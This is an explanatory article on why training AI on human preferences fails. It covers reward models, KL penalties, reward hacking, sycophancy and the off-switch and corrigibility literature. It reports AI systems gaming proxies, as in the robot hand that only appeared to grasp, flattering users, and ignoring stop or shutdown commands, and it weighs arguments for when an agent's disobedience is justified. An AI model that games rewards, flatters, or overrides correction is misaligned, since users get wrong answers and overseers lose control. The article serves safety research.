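# How training on human preferences fails: overriding, drift and sycophancy

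## Preference proxies, ratings and usefulness

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Developers use it for tasks where nobody can write down a formula for doing well. OpenAI and DeepMind scaled it up in 2017 on video games and simulated robots, and it later became a standard stage in training chatbots. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early failure with a simulated robot hand whose task was to grasp objects. Human evaluators watched pairs of video clips and picked the one in which the robot seemed to do better. The hand ended up between the camera and the object, where it only looked as if it was grasping.

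In this case, a rating was an evaluator's judgment that one clip looked better than another. The training software turned many of these judgments into a score, and training aimed only to raise that score. The score was a preference proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, built from their ratings, comparisons or clicks. The true objective, what the designers actually wanted, was for an object to be held, but the data did not record whether it was.

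Training on human preferences can fail because the score mispredicts the ratings or because the ratings don't reflect the objective. The robot hand was an example of the second problem. Evaluators could not judge depth from the video, and more clips from the same camera would probably have reinforced the mistake. OpenAI fixed it by drawing thick white lines into the scene so that people could estimate depth. This was easy to fix because everybody knows what grasping is and the designers could see that it wasn't happening. Someone who rates a chatbot's advice on a tax return may have no similar way to get the information they need to judge it.

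For a system that gives advice or writes code, the true objective usually includes usefulness, meaning how much an output helps a person reach their goal. Usefulness is measured by outcomes, such as whether the code runs or the tax return is right, not by the person's opinion of the output.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The method behind the robot hand comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Contractors compared pairs of one-to-two-second clips, taking three to five seconds per pair to choose the better clip. Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took about 900 comparisons, less than an hour of one person's time, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of practice. The method needs a proxy because people judged less than 1% of what the system did, and a learned score had to cover the rest.

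Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to a general-purpose language model in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started with GPT-3, which could continue a text but followed instructions poorly, and trained it to imitate answers that contractors had written. The resulting model was their base policy. A policy is the system seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability, and the base policy is the policy before any optimisation against the proxy.

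About 40 contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons, so 33,000 prompts produced many of them.

From these they fitted a reward model, a language model altered so that it outputs a single number for each answer. The usual assumption linking the numbers to people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If answer A has score $r_A$ and answer B has score $r_B$, then

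$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Fitting means adjusting the model until these predicted probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. If the two scores are equal, the predicted win rate is 50%. A lead of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of one beating the other.

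The predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 7 doesn't by itself show whether an answer is good. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Nathan Lambert makes the related point that the preferred answer in a pair is often incorrect. It was only better than the alternative shown, and both may have been wrong.

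The comparisons are also noisy. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since raters make some mistakes however obvious the right choice is. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and reward models trained on some contractors' choices predicted the others' choices about 70% of the time. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) puts the usual maximum accuracy of reward models at 60–75%. A reward model therefore gets a quarter or more of individual choices wrong before any optimisation begins, though some of that error comes from disagreement between people, which no model could remove.

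The last step is to optimise the policy. The system writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left to itself this could carry the policy anywhere that happens to score well, so the standard objective includes a brake. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\text{expected reward} \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

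The KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the trained policy equals the base policy, and it grows when the trained policy often produces outputs that the base policy rarely produced. The optimisation strength β sets how strongly training favours reward, and a larger β means a weaker penalty for moving away from the base policy.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the exact solution that the objective has in the ideal case. This solution multiplies the base policy's probability for each output by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the output's score, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the base policy gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, and B scores one point higher. B's share rises to 23% at β = 1 and to 69% at β = 3, whether or not B deserved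 the extra point.

Here β has the meaning that Shapira and colleagues give it, so a larger β means stronger optimization for reward. Many papers use β the other way round. Ouyang and colleagues multiply the KL penalty by β, as does Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, so in their notation a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) appear constantly in this literature. PPO, which Ouyang and colleagues used, samples outputs, scores them and shifts the policy towards the better-scoring ones in steps that are kept small. DPO trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. It still relies on a proxy, because the pairs record what raters liked.

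Best-of-N draws N outputs from the base policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, without training the policy. In the example above, B is selected whenever it appears among the draws, which happens 10% of the time with one draw, 34% with four and 81% with sixteen. N has roughly the same role as β has in training. Some writers call this method rejection sampling. The RLHF Book uses that name only for the variant in which developers then train the model on the selected outputs.

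Training on human preferences worked well for Ouyang and colleagues, so the robot hand isn't necessarily the typical outcome. Their contractors preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only what is in the source text, the models trained on preferences made things up in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3. These rates matter more here than the contractors' preference, because they are closer to a fact about the outputs.

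For training, the contractors put helpfulness to the user first, but for the final evaluation the researchers asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The researchers therefore knew that their proxy differed from their objective in at least this respect. They optimised it anyway because training on any other priority would have required difficult design decisions, which they left to future work.

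### Overriding, drift and sycophancy

Researchers call it reward hacking when the proxy score rises while the true objective falls, or over-optimisation when the cause is simply optimising the proxy too hard. Lambert's *Over Optimization* distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does worse on new ones, whereas an over-optimised model has improved at what the proxy measures, even on new prompts. Because the fault is in the proxy itself, testing on new prompts with the same reward model won't reveal the problem.

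Overriding happens when the trained system follows the proxy over a conflicting signal that was meant to guide it, such as a correction, an instruction or a more reliable reward. For example, a user asks a writing assistant for a one-sentence answer and gets five paragraphs, because raters tended to favour longer answers and that tendency outweighed the instruction in training.

Drift is movement of the trained policy away from the base policy, into behaviour on which nobody has checked the proxy. For example, a cooking assistant whose raters compared ordinary weeknight recipes might, after long training, propose dishes unlike anything they saw. Some may be excellent and some inedible, but the reward model's scores for both are guesswork. Lambert mentions that language models can end up repeating rare fragments of words because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores. Drift alone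 is not a fault, though, because all successful training moves the policy.

Sycophancy is agreeing with, validating or flattering a user who needs correction or qualification. For example, a user shares a business plan with an addition error in the revenue forecast, and the chatbot replies that the numbers look solid. The best-known case at scale is OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025. For their mathematical analysis, Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy more narrowly, as agreement with a false belief that the user's message signals. This excludes errors that the model would have made anyway. A fair test therefore has to compare answers with and without the user's opinion in the prompt, or it will count errors caused by ignorance as sycophancy.

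Sycophancy has a fairly settled core meaning, but "overriding" and "drift" are descriptive labels with several senses in the literature. "Override" often refers to a person overruling a machine, which is nearly the reverse of the meaning here. Shapira and colleagues write of "behavioral drift" when a policy shows some behaviour more or less often than before, whereas the RLHF Book uses "drift" both for a policy moving away from its starting point and for human preferences changing over time. The failures also overlap. If the user with the business plan had asked for blunt criticism, the praise would have been both sycophancy and overriding.

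### Who gives the rating, and when

Most of the examples so far rely on annotator feedback, which consists of ratings by people paid to judge outputs. User feedback comes from people using the product, who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down or choose between two answers side by side. They also give indirect signals. Lambert lists asking for a new answer, closing the tab and writing an angry reply. Some companies train on user feedback, while others only use it to compare models.

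Annotators have instructions and, usually, some training. The contractors hired by Ouyang and colleagues passed a screening test and could ask the researchers about hard cases in a shared chat room. But other people had written most of the prompts, so the contractors didn't know the user's situation and had to infer from the text what the user wanted. Because of cost, most comparisons were judged by only one contractor. The paper acknowledges that its model reflects the preferences of these contractors, of the researchers who wrote the instructions, and of the customers whose prompts they used. It adds that a customer might want a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want.

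Users know what they wanted, but they are often badly placed to spot an error. Many of them ask because they don't know the answer, and they have a stake in hearing that they were right. Lambert reports an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. Splitting the roles might reduce sycophancy, but it would make long conversations hard to rate, because the person talking to the model has to choose an answer before the conversation can go on.

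Annotators and users normally rate an answer as soon as they have looked at it, before its consequences appear. A student may like a worked solution, learn nothing from it, and fail an exam a few days later. Ouyang and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when judging harm. Early in the project they asked contractors whether each output was potentially harmful, but they dropped the question because it took too much speculation about how people would use the text. They asked instead about things a reader can see on the page, such as violent content. This was sensible, but it meant that contractors no longer assessed the consequences of the text.

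Immediate ratings often match later benefit. A clear answer, for example, is both pleasant to read and easier to act on. But a dataset of immediate ratings doesn't record the cases where the two differ.

### Human preferences in training in 2026

Developers now combine training on human comparisons with other methods. The RLHF Book (print edition, July 2026) covers preference training alongside imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on checkable rewards, where a program tests whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code runs. The published recipe for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, ends with a stage that mixes checkable rewards with scores from preference-based reward models.

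AI judges now do some of the rating. They pick the better of two answers, or grade an answer against a written list of criteria. According to the RLHF Book, academic studies find that preference data from AI judges performs about as well as human data, yet the leading laboratories still guard their human data as a competitive advantage. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much human and AI data went into the latest models. AI judges are also known to favour long answers and text that resembles their own output, so their ratings, like human ratings, are only a proxy for usefulness.

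Companies also publish written specifications of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. A specification can state that a model should not flatter, but outsiders can do little to check how it is turned into instructions for annotators or whether the finished model follows it. Programs that check arithmetic can't assess tone, personal advice or how firmly to contradict someone. For those, the training signal still comes mostly from human preferences, either given directly or imitated by an AI judge.

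## Theory of overriding: when the proxy outweighs the intended signal

Developers often train a chatbot on several rewards at once, such as a score for factual accuracy, a score from a reward model and a signal from users' clicks. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply each by a weight and add the results. A new reward can then reverse a correct ranking from an older, better reward.

### Adding rewards together

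Suppose a user asks whether their essay's argument holds up, and it doesn't. An honest answer scores 1.0 on accuracy and 0.2 on approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.4 on accuracy and 1.0 on approval. With a weight of 1 on accuracy and $w$ on approval, the honest answer totals $1.0 + 0.2w$ and the flattering one $0.4 + 1.0w$.

| Weight on approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
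| 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.40 |

With no weight on approval, the honest answer scores 0.6 higher, and each unit of weight on approval reduces that lead by 0.8. The flattering answer wins once the weight exceeds 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. At a weight of 0.8, the flattering answer wins even though accuracy still has the larger weight, because the two answers differ more in approval than in accuracy.

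A reward's influence depends on the scale of its scores as well as its weight. If raters scored approval out of 10 instead of out of 1, the threshold would drop to 0.075. The influence also varies from question to question. When the essay is good, the accurate answer is also the pleasant one, and the approval reward does no harm at any weight. Adding an approval signal may therefore barely change average accuracy while ranking the pleasant answer above the accurate one on the smaller number of questions where users are wrong.

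The weights determine which answer training favours, and the optimisation strength β determines how far the policy moves towards it. At a weight of 1, the flattering answer's reward is only 0.2 higher than the honest answer's. If the base policy gives the flattering answer 10% of the time and the honest answer 90%, the exact solution from the previous section raises the flattering answer's share to 23% at β = 5, 45% at β = 10 and 86% at β = 20. OpenAI gave a broadly similar explanation for its GPT-4o update, saying that new signals had weakened its primary reward.

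A single reward model also weighs features such as correctness, length and tone against each other. Fitting the model to people's choices gives each feature whatever influence best predicts them, without anyone setting the weights by hand. Some reward models barely use the question when they score the answer.

One remedy is to keep the signals apart for as long as possible. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) makes a theoretical case for this using a model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome. Weighting one kind of error more heavily during training affects which distinctions the model learns, as well as the cutoff for acting. If only the cutoff changed, a user could shift it back later. But together with the usual penalties on complexity, the weights can push a likely case and an unlikely case towards the same score, and then no later cutoff can separate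 them. Gans also applies the argument to RLHF, where training towards one fixed weighting helps if the objective is right and stable, but can amplify the error if the learned reward is wrong. The result depends on a condition that fails for some common weightings, and it can also reverse when people find raw probabilities too hard to use.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks the rewards instead, with gaps between the weights so large that a lower reward can't outweigh a higher one. Deference to people, access to the off switch, truthfulness and low impact all rank above the reward for the task. In the essay example, suppose differences in accuracy below 0.1 don't matter. If approval has a weight below 0.1, it then affects only the choice between answers of about equal accuracy. But the ranking protects the accuracy score rather than accuracy itself, so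 if the score comes from a faulty fact-checker, the fact-checker's mistakes are also guaranteed to outweigh approval.

### The off-switch game

Overriding can also happen in a system designed to learn what people want. In an assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a human and a machine share a goal that only the human knows, and the machine infers it from what the human does. The machine treats an order as evidence about the goal and weighs it against its other evidence.

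*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this set-up to examine when a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to the human, $U$. It can act without consulting the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's payoff equals the human's.

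A rational human allows the action exactly when it is good, so waiting keeps the good outcomes and removes the bad ones. If a good action is worth +1, a bad one −1, and the robot is 95% sure this one is good, acting at once has an expected value of 0.90 and waiting has 0.95. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to both good and bad outcomes.

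They then let the human make mistakes, mostly on actions that matter little. If the robot's estimate of $U$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of waiting over its next best option is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi'(U)$ measures how quickly the human's probability of giving permission rises with the value of the action, and $\Pr(C)$ is the probability that the human reverses the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from an informed answer, and the second is what it would lose if the human's corrections were random. As the robot becomes certain, $\sigma^2$ falls to zero and only the loss remains, so a robot that is certain waits only for a human who makes no mistakes. The paper's example is a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler. The car is certain that it should drive safely to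 its destination, and the toddler can't judge when stopping would help, so the car shouldn't offer an off switch.

Designers can't fix this just by making the robot more uncertain. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot did the most good when its stated uncertainty matched its actual uncertainty. Extra uncertainty made it defer more and achieve less, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

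### When an order fails to change the agent's mind

Suppose an agent is again 95% sure that an action is good, and people say "stop" in 80% of bad cases and 20% of good ones. After hearing "stop", the agent computes

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{stop}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.2}{0.95 \times 0.2 + 0.05 \times 0.8} = 0.83$$

The agent starts with odds of 19 to 1 that the action is good. "Stop" is four times as likely when the action is bad as when it is good, so hearing it lowers the odds to 4.75 to 1. The agent is still 83% sure, and it proceeds if the harm from a bad action would be about equal to the benefit of a good one. If the harm were more than 4.75 times the benefit, the first "stop" would be enough to make it stop. A second independent "stop" would lower its confidence to 54% and a third to 23%, though one person repeating the word doesn't supply independent evidence.

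In the off-switch game, where the human's answer is binding, this agent would do better by acting at once, with an expected value of 0.90, than by asking and obeying, with an expected value of 0.75.

If the 95% is right, ignoring "stop" is the better choice on average. But suppose the 95% came from a flawed proxy, such as a reward model fitted to raters who missed a common error, and only half of such actions are good. Then only 20% of the actions that draw a "stop" are good. The agent applies the rule of probability correctly, but because it starts from 95%, it still computes 83% and proceeds.

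*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studied agents that can disregard orders. In each round a human orders a robot to take one of several actions. The robot sees the features of each action but doesn't know how much the human cares about each feature, so it estimates this from the orders. The researchers measured how often the robot obeyed and how much extra reward it earned compared with always obeying. With an accurate model of the human, the best robot does at least as well as a blindly obedient one, and it obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. Less rational humans stand to gain more from a robot that sometimes disobeys, but their orders are also noisier evidence, so the robot takes longer to learn what they want.

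They then gave the robot wrong models. Misjudging how error-prone the human is changed the choices of the theoretically optimal robot, but not those of a simpler robot that picks the preferences that make the observed orders most likely. Irrelevant extra features made the robot more obedient than an accurate model would have, but it still outperformed a robot that always obeyed. When the robot lacked features that the human cared about, it obeyed too little and could do worse than the always-obedient robot.

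Missing features are harmful because they can cause a system to treat informative feedback as error. Suppose a route planner accounts for time and tolls but not scenery, and the driver keeps ordering it to take the coast road. No weighting of time and tolls makes that road the best choice, so the planner treats the orders as mistakes. The orders are evidence that the driver values scenery, but the planner's model can't represent that preference.

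Milli and colleagues propose a test for this. The robot obeys for an initial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks how often the ordered action is the one its model rates best, once the model has been updated on that order. If the match is poor, the robot keeps obeying. In simulation, the test improved results when features were missing and worsened them only slightly when none were.

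Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, replied that a last-resort shutdown command shouldn't depend on the rest of the system being correct. In Carey's game, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a gamble that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a programming error has flipped a sign, so the robot calculates the bad gamble's value as +54 instead of −50. The faulty robot then calculates that the gamble is better than the safe action either way, so it gambles whatever the human orders. The error and a bad gamble coincide in 5% of cases, which lowers the average result by 2.5. No outcome in the game is worth more than 2, so the human can expect to lose overall.

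Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to gain by ignoring it. Hard-coding obedience to the command lets the human earn 0.9 on average, unless the robot can avoid the situation where the command works. Carey notes that a wrong prior (the robot's starting probabilities) can do the same damage as the flipped sign. The initial obedience test can also miss the problem. If the robot's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same, the robot predicts the human's orders perfectly, passes the test, and may then take the bad action every time. Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even when the rest of the system is wrong.

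### Later work on correction

An agent without programming errors can still fail to defer. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) relaxes three assumptions of the off-switch game. The first change is to let the game last many rounds. Suppose it lasts 100, action A is worth −1 and action B is worth +1. If the robot proposes A and the human tells it to shut down, the robot's best policy is to stay on, because B may be worth trying in the remaining 99 rounds. Letting the human answer "wait" as well as "shut down" fixes this, since "shut down" then means that no action is worth taking. The other two changes, letting the human make mistakes and penalizing use of the human's attention, also weaken deference. But the disobedient robots in the paper's examples typically pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to take the action the human has just rejected.

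Deference can fail even with a perfectly rational human if the human and the assistant know different things. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), a user knows which version of an operating system is running, and an assistant knows which version a file-deletion script was written for. Running the wrong script is nearly harmless in one case and crashes the computer in the other. If the assistant always asks first, the pair's average reward is 1. If it asks only before running the script that could cause a crash, the average rises to 1.75. Giving the human more information can make the best assistant defer less often.

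*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives a physical example of an order that fails to persuade a robot. A human and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. At one point, shape A requires a sideways placement, while shape B allows either a sideways or an upward one. A sideways move is therefore twice as likely if the human wants A. If the robot begins more than two-thirds sure of B, a sideways move doubles the odds of A but leaves its probability below 50%, so nothing the human does in that step can stop the robot from building B.

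Their solution is a robot that assumes the human chooses moves partly to send a message. The robot then interprets a sideways move as A and an upward move as B, and responds correctly whatever it believed at the start. This works in games where the human can signal each goal without giving anything up. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives more general conditions under which an assistance-game agent shuts down when it should. The conditions include that the human never asks for shutdown unnecessarily and that the agent knows what the human has observed. Neither is easy to guarantee outside a game.

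### What an incomplete proxy leaves out

A proxy that omits something people value gives it a weight of zero. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when a system optimises such a proxy for as long as it can. In the paper's model, the world has several attributes, and people are better off with more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. The system's reward depends on only some of the attributes.

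The first result is that if the system settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher. This happens even though the proxy doesn't directly reward lowering the omitted attributes.

They illustrate the model with a content recommender. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being, but reward only the first two. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the recommender starts with 1 each for revenue and quality and 7 each for diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. Optimisation first moves all four towards 5, which raises the total to 20, the best possible. The proxy then keeps rising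 until revenue and quality reach about 7.1 each and the other two fall to zero. The total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start, but a developer who stopped testing halfway would have seen only the improvement.

The main theorem, that the eventual loss can be arbitrarily large, needs two further assumptions. First, going far enough in any direction must make the world either impossible or bad, which holds, for example, when each attribute has diminishing returns. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. If the omitted attributes can't fall far, the system still drives them to their minimum, but the damage is limited and may be worth accepting.

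The theorem describes only the end of the process, so it doesn't predict how soon the decline begins. In language-model training, the KL penalty normally stops the policy well short of the highest possible score. Qualities that a proxy omits or underweights can improve along with the proxy score for a while, as truthfulness did in the models Ouyang and colleagues trained.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine remedies. If the system can hold the omitted attributes constant, every gain on a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain, but it would have to do this for a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. Alternatively, people can keep revising the proxy to reward whatever matters most at the time. This guarantees improvement if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often people intervene. The system must also not obstruct the revisions, so this remedy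 depends on the deference studied in the off-switch game.

### When disobedience is justified

Milli and colleagues point out that a self-driving car should hand control to an owner who objects to its speed in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident. An assistant that never acted without permission would also be close to useless. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that, before picking up each mug, asks whether it should shut down. They prefer a robot that asks only when it is uncertain, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated.

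That proviso is hard to satisfy, because an agent can't tell from its own calculations whether its confidence is justified. In the earlier example, it arrives at 83% whether the original 95% is right or badly wrong. *The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses that an agent also can't work out both what people want and how often they err from their behaviour alone. For example, a writer who keeps rejecting an assistant's edits may dislike them or may fail to see their merits.

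More feedback may not correct the mistake either. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses a theory from economics to describe agents whose available models of the world are all wrong. Such an agent learns only from the consequences of its own actions and adopts whichever wrong model best fits those consequences. Acting on that model can then produce more data that seem to confirm it. Xu, Qu and colleagues report that the behaviour of six families of language models matches their predictions. This supports the theory as a description of behaviour, but it doesn't establish that the language models have beliefs of the kind the theory assumes.

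The case for disobedience is therefore much stronger when the agent's confidence comes from something other than the proxy. A coding assistant that has tested a user's proposed fix and found that it fails has a good reason to object. But if the agent's confidence and its judgement that the user is mistaken both come from the same reward model, it has no independent reason to believe the user is wrong. Milli and colleagues expect that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but recommend that they err on the side of obedience for now.

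### From games to language models

An agent in an assistance game assigns a probability to each thing the human might want and updates those probabilities when the human objects. A chatbot trained with standard RLHF has no such explicit step, and its reward model outputs a score without an estimate of uncertainty. When a user later says "stop", the word is more text in the prompt, and the response depends on what training made probable. The off-switch theorem therefore gives no reason to expect such a chatbot to defer. A chatbot that ignores a correction also hasn't necessarily calculated that the user is wrong.

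Researchers have started to build assistance agents on a larger scale. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, which helps people in the video game Minecraft, in a setting with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Even this agent is uncertain only about which goal the human has and assumes that some fixed goal describes what the human wants, which *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues is true of assistance games in general. But a person who asks a chatbot for career advice may not have a fixed goal yet.

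Weighting carries over most directly, since developers do add rewards together, but it is hard to identify from a finished model's behaviour. An overlong answer may come from a reward that favoured length, or the chatbot may be bad at following instructions. Experimenters can narrow this down by changing one thing at a time. *CAVEAT* (2026) does so with language-model agents that shop for laptops for users who want both a light laptop and long battery life, and give neither priority. The agents usually bought whichever laptop, of those they had inspected, was best on the preference mentioned first. They did so in 45 of 50 purchases with one order and 41 of 50 with the other, and claimed in their explanations that the user had prioritised that preference. The order of the words had set a weight that the user never gave, but the experiment doesn't show whether training on human preferences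 was the cause.

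## Theory of drift: why distance from normal behaviour cannot sort good from bad

The KL penalty depends only on how far the policy has moved from the base policy, and distance alone can't show whether the new behaviour is better or worse. Gans gives an example with three possible answers, small enough to work through in full.

### A rare answer with a high score

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
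|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the base policy | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| True quality | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Proxy reward | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

The proxy reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature that raters happened to like. A, B and C have true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the base policy gives them probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, so average quality is 0.743. The proxy looks reliable under this policy, with a correlation of 0.88 with true quality, because C is rare and the proxy ranks A above B. But C has so much of the spurious feature that its proxy reward is the highest, so full optimisation gives it all the probability, and average quality falls to 0.4.

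Now suppose C is brilliant, with a quality of 1.0 and very little of the spurious feature, so its proxy reward is still 0.64. Training uses only the base probabilities and the proxy rewards, which haven't changed, so it produces the same policy as before at every optimisation strength β.

| β | Share of answer C | KL divergence (nats) | Average quality if C is poor | Average quality if C is brilliant |
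|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 4% | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| 30 | 7% | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 23% | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| 200 | 69% | 2.30 | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| 400 | 99% | 3.84 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

A policy that always gives C has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.02) = ln 50, or 3.9 nats (the unit when the logarithms are natural), whether C is harmful or brilliant. A and B are common answers, and a policy that always gives either one has a divergence of 0.71 nats, although A is much better than B.

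Replacing KL divergence with another measure of distance doesn't help, because any measure computed only from the two policies' probabilities gives the same result for both versions of C. Best-of-N has the same weakness, since it picks C whenever C is among the draws, and with 35 draws that happens more than half the time.

If C is poor, quality still rises at first, because training moves probability from B to A. Quality peaks near β = 30 and drops below its starting level only at about β = 121. A developer who sees only the proxy reward and the KL divergence cannot tell when the peak has passed.

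### Why almost every proxy can mislead

When a policy may give any probability to each action, hardly any proxies stay safe however far the policy moves. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward. They prove that in this setting, unless the true reward is the same for every policy, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give every policy the same score, which makes it useless for training.

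Ranking the answers correctly isn't enough. Suppose A, B and the poor C have qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and a better proxy scores them at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. The order is right and only B's score is wrong. A policy that always gives B has an average proxy reward of 0.5 and an average quality of 0.6. A policy that gives A 30% of the time and C 70% of the time averages 0.55 on both. Moving from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the quality.

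This happens because average reward is linear in the probabilities. With three answers, the possible policies fill a triangle. Policies of equal true quality lie on parallel lines across the triangle, and so do policies of equal proxy reward. If the two sets of lines run in different directions, then from any point inside the triangle some small step raises the proxy and lowers the quality. Skalse and colleagues show that considering only policies that already score close to the best on the proxy doesn't help, because those policies still fill a region with room to step in every direction.

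Useful unhackable proxies can exist when the set of policies is finite. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, which the owner values equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. In this example, a proxy can safely omit rooms only if they are together worth no more than any single room it includes. This exception doesn't cover language models, because they don't choose from a short list of policies.

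Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward, even if no training run would find that pair. It also counts as hackable because of behaviour with a high true reward and a low proxy reward, which is usually harmless. They give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. The theorem therefore shows that reward hacking is possible for almost any proxy, but not how likely it is or how far a developer can safely optimise.

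### When a small KL divergence allows a huge score

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether keeping the KL divergence small is safe depends on how often the reward model makes enormous mistakes. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

They treat the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$, so that errors above 1,000 occur in one output in a billion. Producing such outputs 1% of the time adds at least 10 points to a policy's average reward and moves it 0.15 nats from normal behaviour. Errors above a million occur in one output in $10^{18}$. Producing such outputs once in 100,000 times also adds at least 10 points,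 but moves the policy only 0.0003 nats.

In general, suppose a policy produces errors above $t$ with probability $c/t$. It gets at least $c$ points from them, at a cost of roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{1}{\Pr(\text{error} > t)}$$

If the errors have a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence required shrinks towards zero as $t$ increases. If the chance of an error above $t$ is $e^{-t}$, the logarithm equals $t$ and the divergence stays at about $c$ nats. Raising the reward by ten points then requires about 10 nats, however extreme the errors are.

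If true quality is light-tailed, it can barely change when the KL divergence is that small. So when errors are heavy-tailed, some policies have an enormous proxy reward and almost no measured drift, but are no better than the base policy. Training won't necessarily find them. Kwa and colleagues expect that the KL divergence will more likely grow under the usual penalty, which may allow real gains. They are more worried about systems that hold the KL divergence to a fixed target. Once the average reward is large, making rare errors more extreme raises it with less KL divergence than improving the ordinary answers does.

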